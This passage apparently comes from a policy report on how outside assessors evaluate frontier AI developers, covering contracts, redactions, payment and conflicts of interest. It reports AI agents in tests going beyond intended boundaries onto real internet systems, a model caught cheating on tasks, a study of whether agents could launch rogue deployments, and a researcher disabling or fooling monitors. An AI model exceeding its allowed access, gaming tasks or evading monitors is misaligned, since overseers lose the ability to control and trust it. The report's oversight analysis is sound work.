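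An assessor that reports on its own failures faces much the same temptations as a developer. METR's admission of these mistakes is believable because it makes the organisation look careless, but its reassurance that nothing sensitive escaped calls for the same caution as a developer's would. An outside security firm did confirm METR's findings about the March theft. METR published the account on 31 August, several months after both incidents, having shown the text to some of the AI companies it works with and made minor changes to the wording.

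METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and improved its monitoring. A developer choosing an assessor should ask for an outside test of such protections and agree with the assessor on how quickly each will tell the other about a breach. The developer could instead keep all the evidence on its own premises. This reduces the risk of a leak but gives the developer more control over what the assessor can copy, compare and return to later.

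Tests can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, models being tested by two outside partners, the UK AI Security Institute and the cybersecurity testing company Irregular, went beyond the intended boundaries and reached real systems on the internet. OpenAI reported that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access but had not told the AI agents how they could use it. Irregular had intended to keep its tests offline but had set up the environment incorrectly. The institute recorded 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's.

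Testers sometimes need to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so a ban on such tests would leave developers and the public less informed. But the testers then have to supply the protection the safeguards normally provide. They should tell the model exactly what it may access, check that the environment is isolated, and watch the test closely enough to stop it. The UK institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but that was three days after the evaluation began.

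The institute detected the problem on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would not necessarily have prevented this delay, because the 72 hours start when the developer learns of an incident, not when its tester does. Contracts for dangerous tests should therefore require the tester to notify the developer and any victims within hours. They should also name a second assessor, because a tester whose mistake contributed to an incident should not judge how serious it was.

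## Agreeing on access, redactions and the right to publish

Before testing starts, a developer and an assessor usually agree in a contract on what the assessor may see and what it may publish. Two published sets of terms show how much these agreements can differ. OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. In May 2026, METR described the terms of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that produced METR's first Frontier Risk Report.

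### What OpenAI's testers agreed to

OpenAI's excerpts allow testers to use their work for non-commercial research and publication on two main conditions. Testers may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and they must get OpenAI's written approval for anything they want to publish.

The agreement's broad definition of confidential information covers whatever a tester learns about OpenAI's business, products or research while doing the work, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. It also covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. If a tester measures how well an unreleased model plans a cyberattack, the score is OpenAI's confidential information, even if the tester designed the test.

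Releasing the model lifts part of this restriction, but the definition counts each version separately. A tester that had only an early version, as METR did with GPT-4, might still not be free to publish its results after the launch. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then the tested model would probably be obsolete, since METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than a year later.

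OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to make sure they are accurate. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI to those two reasons, set a deadline for its review or let the tester appeal. The excerpts come from more than one agreement, and the full contracts may contain such terms.

OpenAI appears to have used this power lightly in at least one case. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, as they had for its GPT-5 report the year before. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was only a check for confidential information, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. The post includes the unflattering finding that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

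But METR could not have enforced an informal understanding if OpenAI had changed its mind. METR warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### How METR's pilot worked

The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

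The companies first gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text they generate while reasoning). They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

METR combined this with its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one in which agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also used incidents that companies had reported to it privately and the results of a separate exercise in which one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems from inside the company.

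METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. They could comment, and METR made minor corrections and additions, but it did not need their approval to publish.

The report concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It also reported that METR's researcher had disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. The pilot's terms therefore allowed METR to publish an embarrassing fact about a named company if that company agreed.

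| Term | OpenAI's published excerpts (2025) | METR's pilot (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted information | Almost anything the tester learns, unreleased models' outputs, the tester's work product and the agreement itself | Each company's non-public information |
| Approval of non-public facts | OpenAI, in writing | The company they concern |
| Approval of the report's text | OpenAI, in writing | No company |
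| When the company sees the text | Before deciding whether to approve it | A week before publication, as a courtesy |
| Telling readers about redactions | Not covered | METR says whether redacted information was important to its conclusions |
| Withdrawal | Not covered | A company can leave silently until it approves the release of any of its information |

The main difference is that the pilot separated facts from judgements. A company could stop METR from publishing a number but could not rewrite the conclusion METR drew from it.

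OpenAI approved the GPT-5.6 Sol post only five weeks after METR published the Frontier Risk Report, and METR based its Sol evaluation partly on updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire. The same developer and assessor can evidently work under quite different terms within a few weeks, so readers should check the terms of each report.

### What a redaction statement tells readers

The Frontier Risk Report opens with a statement from METR that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes nearly the same wording from METR's report on that hack. An assessor can also comment on what a developer removes from its own report, as METR (2026) did after reading an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

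Without such a statement, readers might not be able to tell a complete report from one that had lost its best evidence. But the statement depends on what the assessor considers important. METR admits that the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. It also admits that it did not mention these removals because it did not consider them highly relevant to its conclusions, and that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls. For example, it objected to redactions only if they passed a relatively high bar.

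Details that each seem minor can matter a lot together. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a company removes ten independent details, each of which is 1.2 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Seeing any one of them would raise the reader's belief only to 55%, but seeing all ten would raise it to 86%. METR saw the details before the companies removed them, so the redactions don't weaken its own conclusions, but they do make its reasoning harder for readers to check.

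A redaction statement can also leave out whether the missing evidence was alarming or reassuring. The assessor could truthfully publish the same statement if a company removed ten details of either kind.

METR gave readers more help in its November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR had the right to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

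METR found some of these redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It warns staff about a similar problem in its confidentiality policy, described in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026). If employees freely confirm that METR does not have access to certain models, an outsider can work out which models it does have access to. A contract therefore cannot require a full description of every redaction, but it could require the assessor to state the general subject of each important redaction, the developer's reason for it, and whether the assessor agreed with that reason.

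### Leaving without telling the public

METR's pilot also let each company withdraw for any reason without the public finding out. This right lasted until the company approved the release of any of its non-public information. METR wrote its private reports before that point, so a company could read METR's findings about it and then withdraw.

If developers with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the public report will make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 developers receive alarming private reports and 10 of those 20 withdraw. The public report would then show alarming results for 10 of the remaining 90 developers, so a reader would put the rate at 11% when it was really 20%.

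A company could also use the right to exit silently as leverage, by hinting that it would leave unless the assessor dropped a finding. METR has not reported any such threat, but it says it offered this right partly to maintain good relations with the companies.

In METR's defence, four competing companies were trying a process with no established template, and they gave METR more access and editorial independence than it had received in earlier evaluations. Some might have refused to join if withdrawing would have drawn press coverage. A company might also leave because it was short of staff, and the public could wrongly assume it had something to hide.

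These reasons are weaker for later rounds. METR designed the exercise to be repeated and tentatively planned another for late 2026. Readers know which four developers took part in the first round, so they would notice if one were missing from the next. A future contract could still allow a developer to leave at any time, but let the assessor publish the dates the developer joined and left, along with the developer's explanation.

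### The industry's case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to worry about what assessors learn. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that ban applied to whole organisations, an assessor could no longer place teams inside several companies at once and compare what they found.

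A Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessments makes the industry's case for confidentiality. It recommends that developers provide only the information an assessment needs and protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also recommends that assessors show they can keep information confidential before they receive it. The report adds that outsiders sometimes cannot repeat a developer's test exactly without learning proprietary techniques, and that detailed descriptions of safeguards could help people get around them.

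This is a strong argument for protecting model weights, because anyone who steals them has the model, and assessors can run most tests without a copy. Deciding on the minimum information for an investigation is harder, because investigators often discover what they need only after seeing some of the evidence. For example, METR and Redwood visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. A contract should therefore let the assessor request more evidence during the work and report any refusal.

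Assessors can also reduce the risk of leaks without giving the developer control over their reports. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise responding to awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Leaks are still possible, as METR's two security incidents in 2026 showed. But a developer worried about leaks has more reason to ask for better security than for the right to approve an assessor's conclusions.

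### Protecting the assessor's tests

Assessors also have to protect their test questions, because a developer that obtains them might train a model on them, perhaps by accident. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve 40 of an assessor's 100 private tasks, and the answers to 30 of the others end up in the next model's training data. The next model might score 70 without being any better at similar tasks outside the test. Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is, if the developer trains it to refuse the dangerous questions in the test but it still answers similar ones.

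OpenAI advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where possible. It also offers some testers "zero data retention", meaning it does not store their exchanges with the model. However, its contract excerpts define the tester's work product as OpenAI's confidential information, and in some agreements OpenAI appears to own this work and license it back to the tester. An assessor should make sure it keeps the rights to its tests, including any it writes during the assessment.

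*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' privacy gets too little attention in existing arrangements for outside access, and that people cannot fully trust an evaluation without that privacy. A developer that can see every question might work out what the evaluator suspects and prepare a defence before the evaluation ends. Having employees watch embedded evaluators would create the same problem.

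Developers need to see some of the test tasks, because a low score may come from a missing file or a wrong answer key. The assessor could show the developer a sample of the tasks after testing and then stop using those tasks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in autumn 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay offering outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later. OpenAI added that developers should still be able to protect sensitive information. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking that evaluators have broad access, control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

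Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This would be a substantial change from June, when OpenAI had to approve METR's entire post.

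On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR would have employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to NDTV, Anthropic was developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
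- METR is in the third, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

METR's terms largely match Amodei's promise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR does not need approval to publish. The first tier's terms do not match the promise. That tier included SecureBio, which was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report.

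Anthropic's explanation is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. This is a sensible reason to limit their access at first, because an inexperienced evaluator might leak something. It is a weaker reason to control what they publish, since Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft or replying in public. An evaluator in the first tier also has a reason to please Anthropic, because Anthropic decides whether to promote it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

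Freedom to publish is less useful if the assessor cannot see important evidence. Anthropic's terms with METR bar it from information about model architecture (the model's design). During the spring pilot, METR used such information to conclude that the companies' most capable models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which makes the models easier to monitor. Without it, METR may find it harder to reach a similar conclusion about a future Anthropic model.

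METR's heavily redacted November report did not test these new terms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded evaluator scheme and was separate from it. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was speeding up Anthropic's research would harm the company commercially and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

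This is a reasonable argument for hiding a specific technique. But almost any good evidence about why research is speeding up could help someone else speed up their own research, so a developer could use the same argument to remove most of the evidence from any report on the subject. Readers cannot tell how many of Anthropic's redactions were necessary.

OpenAI's position has changed too. In October it was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. If those contracts match what OpenAI told Reuters, assessors can disclose major redactions and OpenAI has no right to approve the whole text, but it still decides which facts are confidential. Unless the contracts also drop the 2025 clause that makes their own terms confidential, assessors would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what restrictions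 they had worked under.

### A dispute over one sentence

The effect of these terms is easiest to see in a disagreement. Suppose an assessor's draft contains this sentence: "In March the company's system for monitoring its AI agents was off for eleven days after a move to Harbour, its new scheduling software, and nobody at the company noticed." The developer objects that "eleven days" is false and that Harbour is a secret. It also objects to the last clause because it is embarrassing, though it will probably say that the clause lacks context.

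The assessor checks the logs, finds that monitoring resumed after nine days for most agents and after eleven for one group, and corrects the sentence. The developer has made the report more accurate without exercising editorial control, because the assessor decided what the evidence showed. If they had still disagreed, the assessor could have printed its own figure and the developer's.

The developer may also be right to object to publishing the name Harbour. A rival could learn from it how the company runs its agents, or an attacker could learn which part of the system to target. The assessor can write "after a change to internal software" instead without weakening the finding.

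But the assessor should keep the statement that nobody at the company noticed the failure. The evidence for it is good, since the company learned of the failure only when the assessor asked about it. Readers also need to know, because a company that missed one failure may miss another. If the company has since installed an alarm, the assessor can check that it works and mention it in the next sentence.

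Under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the developer could refuse to approve the sentence without admitting that it was embarrassed, because the whole sentence is based on confidential logs. The informal understanding that METR had in June might have allowed the sentence to be published, but the assessor would have had no legal right to publish it.

Under the terms of METR's pilot, the argument would take place earlier, when the developer decided which facts to release. The developer could refuse to let METR reveal that the monitoring system had ever been off, or let METR report the failure only as one at an unnamed company. METR could tell readers about the redaction if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions. The developer could also make a silent exit, and the public would learn nothing about its monitoring from the report. If it released all the facts and stayed, it could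 ask for gentler wording when it saw the courtesy draft, but METR could refuse.

The pilot's terms therefore protect the assessor's conclusions much better than they protect embarrassing facts, because a developer that can redact any non-public information can remove almost any such fact that the public does not already know.

METR's October terms with Anthropic protect such facts better, because Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions. The name Harbour might fall into a permitted category, but embarrassment would not justify a redaction. If the developer stretched a category to remove the whole sentence, METR could publicly disagree with the redaction but could not reveal what the sentence said.

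A neutral reviewer could settle this kind of dispute. An opinion column in the Financial Express proposes that an independent person with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could cause harm. The public record would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and whether there was any serious disagreement.

In the example, the reviewer would see the full sentence, the logs and the developer's reasons. The reviewer would decide whether each disputed detail would help a rival or an attacker, and whether vaguer wording could preserve the finding. They would probably remove the name Harbour and keep the rest. They could not change the assessor's conclusions or tone.

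A reviewer would make the most difference under terms like the pilot's, which give the developer the final say over its non-public information. The terms in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts would also have to drop the developer's right to approve the text. Otherwise, the developer could still block a sentence after the reviewer had decided it wasn't confidential.

The arrangement has drawbacks. One more person would know the developer's secrets, and someone would have to choose and pay them. Reviewers might also be too cautious, because people will blame them if a damaging secret gets out but will rarely find out if they remove too much. They could make excessive caution easier to spot by publishing how many redactions each developer requested and how many they approved.

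The contract should also stop the review from delaying the report indefinitely. It could give the developer five working days to object and the reviewer three more to decide. If either missed its deadline, the assessor could publish everything except details that might directly help someone cause serious harm.

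## Paying and appointing the assessor

Even an assessor with a contractual right to publish everything may hold back if it hopes the developer will hire it again. Suppose a commercial assessor makes $400,000 a year from one developer and expects the work to last another five years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing this client by 25 percentage points would cost the assessor an expected $500,000. A contract that promises the same fee whatever the assessor finds protects only the payment for the current report.

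An assessor that wants to keep its client can favor it without lying, by treating a borderline result as a pass or deciding that it doesn't need another week of testing. It may not notice that it is doing so. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research arguing that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

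An assessor's other business with the client adds to the problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them.

### Shopping for a lenient rater

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged bundled loans more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies and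 one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business to lose.

A developer can ask several assessors for an opinion and publish the one it likes best, which biases the published result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of three assessors independently has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the developer must publish the first assessor's report, it has a 10% chance of a clean one. If it can hire all three and choose which report to publish, the chance rises to about 27%.

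Anthropic (2026) calls this risk "evaluator shopping" in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments. The shortage of qualified assessors limits the practice for now, but evaluator shopping will become easier as the field grows.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required upfront payment for their ratings. An agency that has already been paid gains less by hinting at a good result. But upfront payment doesn't stop a company from hiding a bad rating, so before each assessment begins, an AI developer should also announce the assessor it has hired.

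### Why a certifier may reveal very little

A certifier that never lies can still tell the public almost nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that can discover the quality of sellers' products and decides how much to reveal to buyers. In a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors makes the most money by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

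To see why, suppose in a simplified example that products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and only the sellers know what each product is worth. The certifier gives the same label to every product that isn't harmful, so labelled products are worth $50 on average. If nearly every seller has the label, buyers assume that a product without it is worthless, so each seller will pay up to $50 for the label.

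If the certifier published exact values instead, its most profitable fee would be $25, and only the better half of sellers would pay it. Buyers would expect an unlabelled product to be worth $25, so a seller whose product is worth less than $50 would earn more by selling it unlabelled than by paying the fee. The certifier would earn an average of $12.50 per seller, a quarter of what it earns from the vague label.

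The result assumes that the certifier has a monopoly and wants only profit, and that each product's quality is fixed before the seller approaches the certifier. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

The assumption of fixed quality matters for AI because a developer can improve its safeguards, and may do so if it expects a good assessment to reward the effort. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) explains that when producers can choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest in it. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier then improves both buyers' information and sellers' incentives, although quality remains lower than it would be if buyers had full information.

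According to *Coarse Grades*, product certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory give participating firms a pass or fail label and typically keep the exact test results confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost.

The model does not fit non-profit assessors well because they aren't trying to maximise profit. It is more useful as a warning about commercial auditors that might sell developers safety certificates. Requiring these auditors to publish their scores and methods would prevent them from profiting by being vague.

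### The experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence that different incentives can make auditors more honest comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

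Under the existing safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

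The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
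- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without the auditors expecting it. For soot and dust from boilers, the old system's auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and they put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The colleges found that 59% of plants were over the limit.

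Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system placed 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work, not from more honest firms joining the new system.

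Average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of it came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

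Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed what plants did when a serious penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

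### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and invent readings as before. If their work is checked but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable. Random assignment also achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

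Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonuses. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed.

In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors across the state. J-PAL reports that software now matches auditors with plants, which pay a fixed price for the audit. The company under assessment can therefore supply the money, as long as it doesn't choose the auditor or negotiate the price. But the original experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

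### How AI assessment differs

Two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model because one is better at drawing out its abilities, whereas teams measuring emissions from the same chimney with the same instrument can expect similar numbers. If assessors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second assessor, a team could lose it by finding something the other had missed. Checks would work better on parts of the job with a clear answer, such as whether the assessor ran every test it reported and counted the results correctly.

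Another way to check assessors is to plant a problem for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A government institute could train a hidden flaw into a model and give the model to several assessors. An assessor that missed the flaw or didn't report it would deserve less trust. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

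Random assignment is also harder with so few assessors and developers. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms did much the same work for hundreds of plants. There are only a few dozen AI assessors worldwide and a handful of frontier developers, and an expert in viruses cannot replace an expert in hacking. A public body could draw lots within each speciality, but some draws might have only two candidates. Assignments would also need to last longer than a year, since an assessor takes time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

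The largest difference between the audits in Gujarat and assessments of AI developers may be legal power. Plants in Gujarat had to submit audits, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study did not submit an audit in a given year, and some of those plants disputed that the rule applied to them. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned assessor can often decline to take part.

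### Who pays AI assessors now

METR accepts no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include several foundations, the UK AI Security Institute, and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. The $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026 will pay for risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents, among other work.

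METR refuses money from developers but accepts free access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. OpenAI, for example, supplied tokens for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, which it defines to include credits for using its models as well as direct payment. By that definition, METR accepts some compensation from developers.

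Free tokens are less worrying than cash, because METR can't use them to pay salaries and nobody can test a model without running it. But METR also uses these tokens, which it would otherwise have to buy, for its general research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could stop supplying them. Developers could reduce this risk by promising a fixed amount for several years that they could not withdraw because of an assessor's findings.

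OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the results of an assessment, and says that some assessors decline payment altogether. The promise rules out the most direct form of pressure, paying for favorable results, but does not limit whom OpenAI hires next time.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, at least until the field has developed better ways to pay (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

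A market fee has some advantages over donations. It is a visible payment for a defined job, and an assessor that charges enough can hire more people as demand grows. But the assessor still has a motive to please developers who might hire it again, as commercial auditors and consultancies do. It could help readers judge how strong that motive is by publishing the share of its income that comes from each developer. An assessor can afford to lose a developer that provides 5% of its income, but losing one that provides 60% might force it to dismiss half its staff.

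### Shares, friendships and the next job

Individual staff can have a financial interest even if their organisation does not. Koivula and Tlaie observe that some assessors will come from AI companies and hold shares they cannot yet sell. If someone has $2 million in a developer's shares and a severe report would lower the share price by 5%, helping to write that report would cost them $100,000.

Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. As worded, the rule doesn't cover shares in a rival, but someone who owns shares in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Assessors should therefore ask about holdings in all frontier developers.

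METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI developers' employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep such gifts below half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

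The hope of a future job is harder to regulate. Barnes wrote that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff and that the companies' soaring pay limits its recruitment. An evaluator who may later apply to a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. A cooling-off period that barred former evaluators from joining a company they had assessed would weaken this motive. It would also make evaluation jobs less attractive, and assessment organizations already struggle to match the companies' pay. Paying people during the wait is one solution, but it would add to the cost of every assessment.

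Friendships are even harder to manage, because no rule can stop people in a small field from knowing one another. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. Readers then know that a conflict exists, but they still have to guess how much it affected the findings.

### Other ways to pay and appoint

Most proposals are meant to stop the developer from both choosing the assessor and controlling its income. Each gives some other group influence over the assessor.

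| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who might put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Pooled levy | Developers jointly | The fund | The industry as a whole |
| Assignment by a public body | Developers at a fixed fee, or the state | The public body, by lot | Officials, and companies that lobby them |
| Official ratings of assessors | Usually the developer | Developer, unless the agency also assigns | The agency that gives the ratings |
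| Philanthropy | Donors | Developer and assessor by agreement | Donors, and developers that control access |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Usually the government | Ministers and legislators |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate any assessor that worked with only one company.

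A pooled fund protects an assessor from one angry client, but it lacks funders with opposing interests, which the Health Effects Institute has. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the industry's Frontier Model Forum should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, a company could withdraw after a harsh report, which a compulsory levy would prevent. Rotating assessors is a weak safeguard by itself. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, but each new auditor had the same reasons to please it.

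Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The agencies could then randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic also suggests pooled or government funding, disclosure of shares and board positions, and cooling-off periods.

This is close to what worked in Gujarat, and a developer's suggesting it is notable because it would reduce developers' control. But Anthropic says only that agencies "could" use ratings and random assignment. It more firmly recommends requiring each large developer to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would let the developer keep choosing its evaluator. As a check, an agency might have the power to act if it decided that an evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough, or had too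 little time or access.

Unlike backchecks, ratings might not measure an evaluator's accuracy. If an evaluator judges a model safe and no disaster follows, the evaluator may have been right or merely lucky. An agency that cannot measure accuracy has to rate the quality of the reasoning, and it might score a well-written report above a well-designed test. Checking whether evaluators find deliberately planted flaws could provide some evidence of accuracy. The agency would also need protection from political pressure, since evaluators that depend on its ratings might avoid findings that officials dislike.

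Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* leaves open whether a government agency should do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's policy proposal for describing how federal law would override state law in much more detail than the institutions that would assess models. Without more detail on those institutions, we cannot tell whether developers could still shop for an assessor.

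Philanthropy pays for much of the independent work, but it can make an organisation dependent on a few donors. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Our Funding* recorded a grant of $22.7 million from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving. Large grants let researchers plan ahead and turn down companies' money. However, donors' views about AI can influence the work, and a foundation can change its priorities for reasons unrelated to the work's quality.

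A publicly funded institute does not depend on companies or private donors, and a government can build expertise that lasts longer than one grant. But governments have their own interests. They may want their country's AI companies to succeed or want to avoid alarming the public, and a new administration can cut the budget. A parliament could reduce this pressure by setting the budget for several years and giving the institute's director a fixed term.

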